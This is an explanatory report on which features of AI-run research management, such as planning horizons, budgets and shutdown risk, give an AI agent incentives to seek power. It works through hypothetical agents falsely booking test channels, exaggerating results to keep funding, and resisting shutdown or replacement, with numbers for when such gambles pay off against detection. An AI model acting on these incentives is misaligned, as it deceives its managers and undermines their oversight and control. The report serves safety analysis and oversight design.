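# Which features of research programme management create instrumental incentives

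## What are normal science, research management and instrumental incentives?

Research programme management means deciding what a line of research will do over time, with what money and equipment, through which actions and by whom. Senior scientists usually do this alongside the science. As AI systems take over more of the science, laboratories could hand them the management too. Writers on AI safety worry that an AI system in charge of a research programme might have a reason to gather more money, machines, access and influence than anyone intended, because these help with nearly any goal, including a scientific one. But management involves different activities, and some of them may not create that reason.

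A search for a better battery electrolyte shows what the bundle contains. The electrolyte of a lithium-ion battery is the liquid that carries ions between the electrodes. Chemists mix it from salts, solvents and additives. There are far too many possible mixtures to try them all, so they pick some, build small test batteries (coin cells) and see how the cells hold up. *ALBATROSS* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that does the mixing, building and testing inside a sealed box of argon. The robot takes about four minutes to mix an electrolyte, assemble a cell and start its test, so it fills its 48 test channels in roughly 200 minutes. Each test then takes about six days of repeated charging and discharging, which limits the robot to 240 cells a month.

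Part of this search is puzzle-solving, as chemists decide which mixture to try next and work out what the readings mean. The review *Data-driven interfacial regulations through molecular additive screening for batteries and electrocatalysis* describes how Ma and colleagues used a statistical model to rank candidates, tested the promising ones and fed the results back into the model. After seven rounds they had four high-performing solvent systems. Interpreting the readings can be just as hard. Lee and colleagues found that cells with nearly the same capacity could differ a good deal in internal resistance, which a chemist then has to explain.

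The rest of the work is management. If the laboratory has 1,000 candidate mixtures and wants three cells of each, one such robot would need twelve and a half months. Somebody has to decide whether to run the programme that long, buy a second robot or cut the list. Somebody also has to decide who gets the test channels when another group needs them, who runs the robot, and what the staff do next. These decisions continue well past the first good result, since Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Experiment-as-Code Labs* that the path from a computational discovery to a deployable technology usually takes a decade or more. They also expect AI to lengthen the queue for instruments, because an AI agent can easily produce hundreds of variants in an hour, while a human scientist might propose a handful of follow-up experiments in a week.

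### Normal science

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) distinguished normal science, in which researchers solve puzzles within an accepted framework of theory and method, from the rarer episodes in which they replace the framework. He called the framework's core a paradigm, an achievement that a whole field recognises and that for a time gives it "model problems and solutions". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Thomas Kuhn*, scientists replace a paradigm after a crisis, when they lose confidence that it can solve some especially troubling puzzles.

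*The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* compares normal research to a jigsaw puzzle, and Kuhn meant the word "puzzle" literally. A jigsaw has a solution, and the solver knows this before starting. Pieces drawn at random from two different boxes would make a hard problem but not a puzzle, because failing at it would prove nothing about the solver's skill. A jigsaw also has rules. A child who arranges the pieces into a new picture, perhaps a better one than the picture on the box, has not solved the puzzle. The solver has to use every piece, turn the plain sides down and fit the pieces together without forcing them.

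In normal science, the paradigm supplies both the puzzles and the accepted standards for solving them. In one of Kuhn's examples, someone who builds an instrument to measure the wavelength of light must show, from established optical theory, that its readings are wavelengths. Otherwise colleagues may conclude that it has measured nothing. In another, eighteenth-century scientists kept failing to derive the moon's motion from Newton's laws. Some proposed changing the law of gravitation at short distances, which would have replaced the puzzle with a different one. In 1750 one of the scientists found out how to apply the existing law successfully.

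Battery research has many puzzles like this. Yang and colleagues used an automated laboratory at the University of Michigan to measure the conductivity of lithium sulphate in water at six concentrations. Conductivity peaked at 2.15 moles per kilogram, and the measurements agreed with earlier published ones. If they had disagreed, most chemists would have suspected the pumps first. The standards also cover workmanship. Lee and colleagues compared 40 cells built by their robot with 40 that a researcher built by hand. After 50 cycles, the relative standard deviation in capacity was 1.21 per cent for the robot's cells and 1.14 per cent for the researcher's. Anything under 1 per cent counts as excellent. Such standards apply to a result no matter who produced it, so people can check an AI system's answers without trusting the system.

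"Find a better electrolyte" may not be a puzzle in Kuhn's sense, because nothing guarantees that some mixture of known salts and solvents will double a battery's life. Kuhn wrote that the really pressing problems, such as a cure for cancer, are often not puzzles because they may have no solution. The programme is a bet that solving a series of puzzles will add up to something useful, and choosing or abandoning those puzzles is a manager's job. Kuhn offers little guidance on that job because, by his own account, he left the social and economic conditions of research out of the book, apart from a few asides.

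This report uses "research programme" in the manager's sense, meaning an organised effort with a budget and staff, such as the electrolyte search. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who argued with Kuhn, used the term for a series of theories that share core assumptions. Scientists protect the core and revise the hypotheses around it when results go badly, and Lakatos judged a programme by whether the revisions led to successful new predictions. Newtonian mechanics is a research programme in his sense. It has no budget or staff and doesn't depend on any one laboratory. The electrolyte search, however, can end when its funding does, even if the theory of electrolytes hasn't changed.

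### Instrumental incentives and power

An instrumental incentive is a reason to bring something about because it helps to reach a further goal. For example, a chemist who orders more coin-cell parts wants them only to get data, and wants the data to make a better battery.

The classic claim about AI is that some means serve almost any goal. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals from being altered and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In a 2008 talk, whose transcript he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so the goal of playing chess is enough to give it a reason to prevent that.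 Space, time, energy and matter would also help it play, and a goal that is only about chess gives no weight to whoever had them before.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these would raise their chances of success across a wide range of situations and final goals (goals pursued for their own sake). He listed self-preservation, unchanged final goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that willpower might resist. His example was tax returns, which people file because not filing gets in the way of other things they want, rather than because they have a drive to file them. The argument therefore assumes that an AI system is good at finding means to its ends, but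 it doesn't need to assume that the system is greedy or ambitious.

Bostrom qualified the thesis by noting that an agent may not find more resources worth acquiring if it has no easy way to get them or turn them into anything useful. But a modest goal does not reliably stop an agent from acquiring resources. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep gathering resources to recheck the count, as long as checking did not use up anything it cared about. Similarly, an agent in the battery laboratory that had already found a mixture good enough to meet its target could keep building cells to be a little surer.

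Researchers disagree about how much the thesis predicts. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) discusses two recent critics. Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not think power is one of them, and Thorstad argues that the formal proofs offered for the claim do not establish it. Tarsney concludes that the claim has some truth but may be of limited use for prediction, because in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by how much power they bring without knowing the agent's goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that schedules coin cells is far from having that chance, so the general thesis does not settle its case, which depends on what its goal is and what it can reach.

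*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses "power" for the type of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment. For the agent that holds it, power is the ability to bring about many different outcomes, whether through money, equipment, access, influence or staying in operation. In a battery laboratory, the password to the robot's scheduler and influence over the person who signs the grant renewals are both forms of power.

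Power-seeking means gaining or keeping more power than an agent's task requires or its overseers have granted. Much harmful behaviour is not power-seeking. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. This harms the other town, but the system has not tried to gain more power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted engineers' attempts to take it off the grid.

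Suppose the managers of the electrolyte programme grant an agent 240 cells a month. The agent has an instrumental incentive to keep every channel busy and waste nothing. That incentive is harmless, and it is why the managers grant the cells. But a 241st cell would also yield data, so the same goal gives the agent a reason to obtain one. It could ask for more cells and accept a refusal. It could also book another group's channels under a false label, or overstate how promising a mixture looks to keep the money coming, and either would be power-seeking. Carlsmith notes that an objective can specify which ways of gaining power are acceptable, so designers have some influence over which ones an agent has reason to pursue.

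Having an incentive also doesn't mean acting on it. Carlsmith remarks that most people would gain from having a billion dollars but never try to found a billion-dollar company, because the odds are poor, yet most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Whether an agent acts on a reason to get more depends a lot on how easily it can get more, which depends on the job people have given it.

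### The four features

Four features of research management bear on what an agent has reason to get and how easily it can get it:

- The planning horizon is how far ahead the consequences lie that an agent's objective counts.
- Control over budgets and equipment is the authority to decide where a programme's money and instruments go.
- Actuation is the ability to change the physical world, for example by driving laboratory robots.
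- Coordination of people is the work of assigning tasks to them and influencing how they carry them out.

The planning horizon is easy to confuse with the length of a task, but it depends on how far ahead the agent's objective counts outcomes. An agent scored only on a six-day cycling test gains nothing from what happens on the seventh day. An agent that spends ten minutes choosing a mixture may have an objective that counts battery sales ten years later.

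Laboratories already separate some of these features from the puzzle-solving. Dave, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous optimization of non-aqueous Li-ion battery electrolytes*, paired the robot Clio with a separate machine-learning program that planned its experiments. Yang and colleagues have since rebuilt Clio's control software with a sharper division, in which AI agents propose hypotheses and write experiments while a different layer of software checks each experiment for safety, assigns the instruments and schedules the work. Their reasons are mostly practical, such as reproducibility and fewer idle machines, but they also want the safety checks to guard against misaligned or malicious experimenters. A person could do some of that layer's work. A human manager here is someone who holds one of the four features on an AI system's behalf, for example by setting its budget or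 approving its next experiment.

An old thought experiment seems to count against any such division. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares repeat Marvin Minsky's example of an AI system whose task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open when they wrote. The system consumes the Earth to build computers that will help with the proof. Its goal is a pure puzzle, and it has no laboratory to manage. But it has much of what a manager has: its objective counts results that arrive only after a vast construction project, it decides what happens to the planet's matter, and it can act on the physical world. The example does not show which of these features causes the disaster.

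If only some of the four features lead to power-seeking, an AI system might do the science without those features and leave them to human managers. This would require a way to test, for each feature, whether an agent could raise its score by gaining power. Normal science would also have to remain transformative, with effects large enough to change an economy or a field of technology, when the AI system doing it lacks the features that fail the test.

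## How can we tell whether a task gives an AI a reason to seek power?

One way is to draw the task as a graph and look for a particular kind of path. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) identifies which path to look for, using causal influence diagrams. These show an agent's decision, the facts around it and the score the agent tries to raise, with arrows for what affects what. Analysts originally drew influence diagrams to help people make better decisions, but Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a machine-learning system will do when its developers train it to maximise a score.

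### Causal influence diagrams

These diagrams have three kinds of node. A decision node is a choice the agent makes. A structure node is a fact about the world, whether or not the agent can affect it. A utility node is part of the score, and no arrows lead out of it. An arrow from A to B means A directly affects B, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows can't form a loop, so anything that changes over time, such as a budget, needs a separate node for each period.

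Suppose an AI agent chooses the plan for this year's experiments in the electrolyte programme, and its score is the number of useful findings. Two paths lead from the plan to the score:

- plan → results → score
- plan → next year's budget → results → score

The plan determines which cells the robot builds, and so what the programme learns. It also affects next year's budget, because the funder looks at how the year went. A bigger budget pays for more cells. "Results" here means all the findings that the score counts.

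An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can raise its score by influencing that variable. Formally, suppose everything stays as it would be under the agent's best plan, except that the budget is set to what it would have been under some other plan, d. The agent has this incentive over the budget if the change alters the expected score, and does so for every plan that ties for best. In symbols, the condition is E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U], where U is the score, X is the budget, X_d is the budget under plan d, and both averages take into account what the agent knows when it decides.

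This example of the swap uses invented numbers. The agent can choose between a careful study and a showy demonstration that impresses the funder. Next year, every 20 cells a month will yield one finding.

| | Careful study | Showy demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Findings this year | 10 | 6 |
| Next year's budget (cells a month) | 200 | 320 |
| Findings next year | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 20 | 22 |

The demonstration is the better plan, with 22 findings in total. If we keep its six findings from this year but swap in the budget that the careful study would have earned, the total falls to 16. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive over the budget, and in this example it acts on that incentive by doing less science this year.

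In practice nobody has such numbers, but Everitt and colleagues proved that we can answer part of the question from the arrows alone. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path, one whose arrows all point the same way, runs from the decision through X to the score. The path is necessary for two reasons. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value under every plan, and the swap changes nothing. If no path leads from X to the score, the swap changes X but not the score.

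An agent has an instrumental control incentive over something only if its decision can affect that thing and that thing affects its goal. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of this work, gives the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has an incentive to control attendance, because the decision affects attendance and attendance affects the test results. Illness among the students also affects the results, but the lecturer has no such incentive over it because the decision doesn't affect who falls ill. An older definition did not require the decision to have an effect, so it gave a chess program an incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation even if the program had no way to bring that about. Similarly, a research agent has no instrumental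 control incentive over money it cannot affect, even if more money would be very useful to it.

The managers of the electrolyte programme can remove the agent's incentive to influence the budget by cutting either the arrow into the budget or the arrow out of it. They could cut the arrow from plan to budget by fixing next year's budget at 200 cells a month whatever the agent does. The careful study would then produce 20 findings and the alternative 16. Or they could cut the arrow from budget to results by counting only this year's findings, which next year's money cannot affect. The careful study would then score 10 and the alternative 6. Either way, the agent no longer has a reason to try to impress the funder. *MONA* (2025) uses the same theorem to show that myopic training, which rewards each action only for its immediate score, cuts arrows of this kind. Designers can also write an objective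 that ignores a chosen path. For example, they could reward a post-recommendation system based on the clicks that a reader's original tastes would predict.

Both changes leave the path from plan to results to score in place. The managers want this, because an agent with no incentive to influence the results would have no reason to do good research.

### What the path test leaves open

A diagram admits an incentive if at least one set of numbers that fits the arrows would produce it. A missing path rules the incentive out whatever the numbers are, but a path shows only that the agent could have it. If the programme already had more test channels than its staff could use, extra money might add no findings, in which case the agent would have no incentive over the budget despite the path. The arrows also don't show how strong an incentive is, or which of two incentives is stronger.

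Ruling out an incentive requires a complete diagram. Drawing the programme with a fixed budget, for example, assumes that the agent cannot persuade the funder to change it. If the agent can, the diagram is missing an arrow and wrongly rules out an incentive. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing the causal structure, but note that many of the arrows follow from the designers' own choices. Causal relationships that change over time are also hard to draw. The theorem covers only one decision, although choosing a whole policy in advance can count as one. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes how later researchers extended these models to several agents and used them to study deception, manipulation and AI systems that tamper with their own rewards.

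The test also leaves out side effects. A plan that fills every test channel may leave another group with none. If that group's work doesn't affect the score, the agent has no instrumental control incentive over it, but the group still loses its channels. An agent could also gain power as a side effect, for example if the staff came to depend on it for scheduling.

Finally, the score in the diagram has to be the one the agent actually pursues. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) distinguishes what training rewards an agent for from what the agent learns to pursue. For example, managers might reward an agent only for this year's findings and end up with one that cares about findings in general, including next year's. They would have removed the arrow from their diagram, but the agent would still have a reason to want the money.

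### From an incentive to a decision

An agent with an incentive over the budget may still choose not to influence it. Suppose the showy demonstration brings in only 240 cells a month, and so 12 findings next year. Its total drops to 18, and the careful study wins with 20. The agent still has the incentive, because doing the careful study with the larger budget would produce 10 findings this year and 12 next year, for a total of 22. But the demonstration is the only way to get that budget, and choosing it would mean four fewer findings this year and only two more next year.

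Carlsmith argued in a 2025 essay that people who write about power-seeking often neglect this step, and that he had left it too vague in some of his own earlier work. He set out three groups of prerequisites for an AI system to "go rogue", by which he means seeking power in problematic and unintended ways:

- Agency: the system makes plans, chooses between them by some criteria, carries out the plan it has chosen, and includes power-seeking plans among those it considers.
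- Motivation: it cares about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period to gain the power and then use it.
- Incentive: given everything it cares about, seeking power looks better to it than its other options.

An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit in principle from hacking into extra computers, but might not have time to do it. Carlsmith thought AI agents already met many of the agency and motivation conditions, at least weakly. Developers aim for most of these properties anyway, because an AI system can't design and run a new experiment without planning. Carlsmith was much less sure about the incentive conditions.

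To assess those, he compares the agent's best power-seeking option with its best alternative. The comparison depends on how satisfied the agent would be with the alternative, how much it wants the power, how likely it is to get it, and how much it dislikes both what it would have to do to get it and the prospect of failing. In his example, an employee could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to live in another country under a false identity. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, whether she likes her job, how she feels about lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

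The electrolyte agent faces a similar choice if it could book another group's test channels under a false label. Its best alternative is to ask for more cells and accept the answer. If the managers usually grant reasonable requests, asking is nearly as good as cheating. If they check every booking, cheating will probably fail, and if they would end the programme on discovering it, the agent would lose a lot by being caught. Training may also have given the agent a strong aversion to false labels. All of these make cheating less attractive, but there is still a path from the agent's decision through the extra channels to its score, so the path test would give the same result whether or not the laboratory checks its bookings.

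Carlsmith divides the remedies into motivation control, which shapes what an agent wants, and option control, which shapes what it can do. Of the two ways to remove the budget incentive, counting only this year's findings is an attempt at motivation control, while fixing the budget is option control because it limits what the agent can affect. Carlsmith thinks people can probably get a great deal of useful intellectual work from AI systems that lack some of the prerequisites, for example because they care only about the near future.

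The comparison is much simpler for an agent that could take over the world easily and in many different ways. It has little reason to fear failure and can probably find a method it doesn't mind using, so even a slight preference for having the power is enough for it to try. According to Carlsmith, much of the classic writing on AI risk focuses on agents like this, which helps explain why it often moves so quickly from "power would be useful" to "the agent will seek it".

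### Does power-seeking follow from almost any goal?

A sufficiently general theorem would make it unnecessary to study each task separately. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to provide one. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count. At 0 the agent cares only about its next reward, and close to 1 it cares about distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones. Turner and colleagues define the power that the agent has in a state s as

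POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s now, V*(s, γ) is the highest total of discounted rewards the agent can expect from s onwards, and E averages over many possible sets of rewards. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent already has, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave, such as shutdown, gives it a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state gives it a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

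Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown comes from counting. Suppose an agent can settle in one of three states, including shutdown, and the rewards are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in only two of the six possible orders. In the other four, a patient agent does best by avoiding shutdown. With a thousand states, shutdown would have the highest reward in only one order in a thousand. They proved a general version, in which "most" goals means most rearrangements of any given set of rewards.

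The shutdown result assumes a patient agent, one that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so that nothing it gives up along the way matters. An agent with a discount rate of 0 goes wherever the next reward is largest, and if every state's reward comes from the same distribution, it has no tendency to prefer states with more options. Turner and colleagues also have results that hold at every discount rate, but these require the environment to have certain symmetries, a condition they describe as hard to satisfy. They conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

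The managers therefore have reason to worry about an electrolyte agent whose objective extends indefinitely into the future, since the funder could end its work at any time, and less reason to worry about one that counts only this year's findings. Even for the first agent, the theorem assumes that it makes perfect decisions and can fully observe its world. The theorem also gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, although designers try to choose good rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits but expect their main conclusions to generalise.

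In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that writers on AI risk often conflate. The first is that power would help with a wide range of goals. The second, which is stronger, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power. The third and strongest is that they would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. To establish that an AI agent would seize power, one has to show that it has no comparable concerns, or that those concerns are too weak to stop it.

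Thorstad does not think Turner and colleagues' theorem can establish the catastrophic claim. The theorem concerns avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, and an agent might do both without disempowering anyone. As the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued, disempowering humanity might even reduce the agent's options, because it could leave fewer others to interact with.

Thorstad also objects to the counting argument. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it might spend its time counting sheep. The same argument then implies that most goals favour going to Dreamland. If agents would go there, designers have an easy way to retire them. If they wouldn't, because one sheep-counting state is much like another, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents do. He adds that an agent acts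 on the values it has, and that training may make most rearrangements of those values very unlikely. For example, he would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and being able to swap those two values on paper doesn't show that he was ever close to robbing her.

These are good objections to forecasts that rely on counting possible goals, but they don't affect the path test, which starts from a particular score and set of causal links. Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that capable AI systems would understand instructions too well to pursue them destructively. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI system that, when told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives tumours to everyone alive so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused on moral grounds. But a model's answer in a conversation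 is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent with a score to raise. The managers of an electrolyte programme also have to worry about much smaller offences, such as an agent exaggerating how promising a mixture is in order to keep its funding. Thorstad's argument is mainly about catastrophe, and it doesn't rule out power-seeking on this scale.

Tarsney finds some truth in the general claim by asking how much anyone could predict about an agent while knowing almost nothing about its goals. He measures power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can choose from. If one option offers everything another offers and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the option widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly does, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept at least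 a small risk to get it.

Information counts as power on Tarsney's definition, because an agent that learns something without giving anything up can still do everything it could do before. So an AI scientist gains some power when it runs a useful experiment, as its managers asked it to do. They therefore can't aim to remove every incentive to gain power in this sense, only incentives to gain more than they have granted.

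A real option rarely offers everything its alternatives do, and when it doesn't, the prediction can fail. Suppose a programme could end in four ways. One option lets the agent rule out any one ending, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it make any one ending three times as likely as each of the others, giving that ending a probability of 1/2. An agent that would be happy with all but one of the endings prefers the first option, because ruling out the bad ending guarantees a good one, while the second option gives at most a 5/6 chance. If the agent wants only one of the endings, it prefers the second option, which raises its chance of getting that ending from 1/3 to 1/2. No ranking of the two options by power predicts both choices. Tarsney proved that, without further assumptions about agents' goals, no complete ranking of options by power can avoid this problem.

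Agents close to absolute power are the exception. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could achieve its goals at least as well as it could from any other position, and being very close to that position is almost as good. Tarsney expects the claim to be much less informative about agents in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and often means giving up other things.

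The electrolyte agent works in a world like that, among people who control its money and machines. Its managers therefore have to look at which forms of power its job allows it to affect, whether those would raise its score, and how the best way of taking them compares with asking for them.

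## Does a longer planning horizon give an AI reasons to gain power?

A longer planning horizon can give an AI reasons to gain power, because power takes time to gain and is useful only if there is time left to use it. In Carlsmith's example, an agent with a ten-minute coding task may not hack into extra computers for this reason. If the agent already had the passwords and could use the machines within seconds, ten minutes might be enough. The length of the horizon therefore matters only relative to how quickly the benefits of power exceed the effort of gaining it.

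### Payback time

A small model with invented numbers makes the comparison exact. An agent's objective counts the results of a programme with T rounds, and the laboratory can run 100 assays in each round (an assay here is the test of one coin cell). The agent can spend the first k rounds gaining capacity instead of running assays. Each later round then yields more by a fraction g. This pays if

(T − k)(1 + g) > T

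which is the same as T > k(1 + g)/g. Suppose the extra capacity takes two rounds to get and raises throughput by half, so that k = 2 and g = 0.5. The break-even point is six rounds. In a programme of four rounds, the agent would run 300 assays instead of 400. In a programme of ten, it would run 1,200 instead of 1,000.

So far we have assumed that the attempt always succeeds. Suppose instead that it can fail, and that failure ends the programme with no results, as might happen if the managers caught the agent stealing test channels. The attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds T/((T − k)(1 + g)). With ten rounds, this threshold is 0.83. As the programme gets longer, the threshold falls towards 1/(1 + g), or 0.67, but never below it. An agent with an even chance of success would decline the gamble in a programme of any length, because a longer programme increases what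 it could lose as well as what it could gain. For the gamble to be worthwhile, success would have to more than double the agent's throughput.

The result is very different if a failed attempt uses up only two rounds and the agent then carries on at 100 assays a round. In that case, the chance of success has to exceed only k/(g(T − k)), which falls towards zero as the programme gets longer.

| Rounds | Assays without the attempt | Assays if it succeeds | Chance needed if failure ends the programme | Chance needed if failure only wastes two rounds |
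|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 300 | never worthwhile | never worthwhile |
| 6 | 600 | 600 | never worthwhile | never worthwhile |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 83% | 50% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 2,700 | 74% | 22% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 14,700 | 68% | 4% |

A long planning horizon makes an attempt to gain power very attractive if the penalty for failure is small, but it does not by itself make a risky attempt worthwhile. An agent with a hundred rounds ahead of it would try a scheme with a one-in-twenty chance of working if the managers' only response to failure was to tell it to get back to work.

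A short horizon also doesn't protect against power that is quick to get. If the agent could gain the same extra capacity by spending a tenth of a round on false bookings, the break-even point would drop to 0.3 of a round, and even an agent that counts only one round would run 135 assays instead of 100. Limiting the horizon works best against slow acquisitions, such as winning over a funder or building a second laboratory, but does little to prevent quick ones, such as the false label on another group's test channels.

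If the programme never ends and the objective has a discount factor γ instead of a fixed limit, gaining capacity is worthwhile when γ^k(1 + g) > 1. With the same numbers, γ must exceed about 0.82, so an agent that values each round at 80 per cent of the previous one would never accept the two-round delay. The model omits reinvestment, in which the agent uses extra capacity to gain still more.

### Shutdown and replacement

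An agent that counts distant results has a reason to stay in operation, like Omohundro's chess robot. If the managers switch it off after the second of ten rounds, it loses 800 assays from its objective unless someone else runs them. An agent that counts only the current round loses nothing. In a causal influence diagram, the long objective adds a path from the agent's decision to whether it is still running next year, and from there to next year's results and the score.

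Replacement is a little different, because the work may continue without the agent. If the agent's objective includes all of the programme's findings, no matter who makes them, it loses nothing by being replaced with an equally good successor and gains from a better one. It has a reason to resist replacement if its objective includes only its own findings, or if the successor would pursue something else. The second case is probably common, since managers often replace an agent to get different behaviour.

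The risk of failure is also a weaker deterrent for an agent whose managers are about to switch it off. Unlike an agent that steals test channels, it will lose the rest of its programme if it does nothing, so a failed attempt to prevent the shutdown may leave it no worse off. Even a small chance of success could then be reason enough to try, unless the agent dislikes what it would have to do. Managers could weaken this incentive by giving the agent something to lose, for instance by letting a cooperative agent's project continue under its successor.

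### Long programmes made of short tasks

An AI system working for research managers who plan for a decade doesn't necessarily need an objective that covers a decade. The length of a programme, the length of a task and the horizon of an agent's objective can all differ. A ten-year electrolyte programme could consist of some 500 week-long tasks. Each week a manager would give an agent the data so far and a question, then judge its answer. If the agent's objective depended only on that answer, only the managers would be planning for the tenth year.

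OpenAI already divides some of its research roughly this way. According to its *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company now has an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI's research programme has lasted much longer than any of these tasks.

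Carlsmith thinks many of the tasks people want from AI systems are so short that even very capable agents would have little reason to gather resources on a large scale. He sees no strong commercial argument for agents that optimise over an unlimited future. But he notes that some jobs seem to need at least a fairly long horizon, such as helping a company grow over five years or managing a retirement portfolio. Running the electrolyte programme until it produces a battery that sells would be another, if managers delegated the whole job to an AI.

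The most widely cited measurements of AI progress use "time horizon" in yet another sense. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates each task by how long it takes a human expert (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it completes about half of such tasks. A model with a 40-hour horizon may take far less than 40 hours to complete one. The figure measures what a model can do, so a model could score very highly while having no goals beyond the current task.

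These task lengths have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) estimates that the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

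The trend is more certain than the individual figures. Cotra gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Such intervals are wide partly because long tasks are expensive to try out on people. In January, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more but had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both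 are tenfold increases in human time.

Success on METR's tasks also seems to overstate how much research an agent can do unaided inside a company. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The ratios are Naam's own, and some gap is to be expected because everyday tasks are messier than test tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46 per cent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

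Agents do worst where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. The article also notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it does, is harder to apply when success is slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction. So dividing a programme into short, checkable tasks suits current agents in any case, and leaves people to make the long-range choices that agents still make badly.

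### Training an agent to ignore later rewards

An agent given a short task may still have a long-term objective, but designers can try to train it to have a short-term one. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a method for doing this while keeping the agent useful for work that needs foresight.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that maximises its present reward plus the rewards it can expect later. At step i, in state s_i, it maximises

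r(s_i, a_i) + E[Σ γ^(j−i) r(s_j, a_j)]

where a_i is the action and the sum runs over all later steps j. MONA replaces the sum with a judgement that an overseer makes about the current action:

r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)

The first term, r^I, is the immediate reward. The second, r^A, is the approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. In the electrolyte programme, one step might be a single batch of cells. The immediate reward could depend on the quality of the data from that batch, while the approval would reflect how much the manager expects the batch to help the rest of the search. The agent can still learn to run a dull calibration experiment that won't be useful for six months, if the manager can see why it is a good idea.

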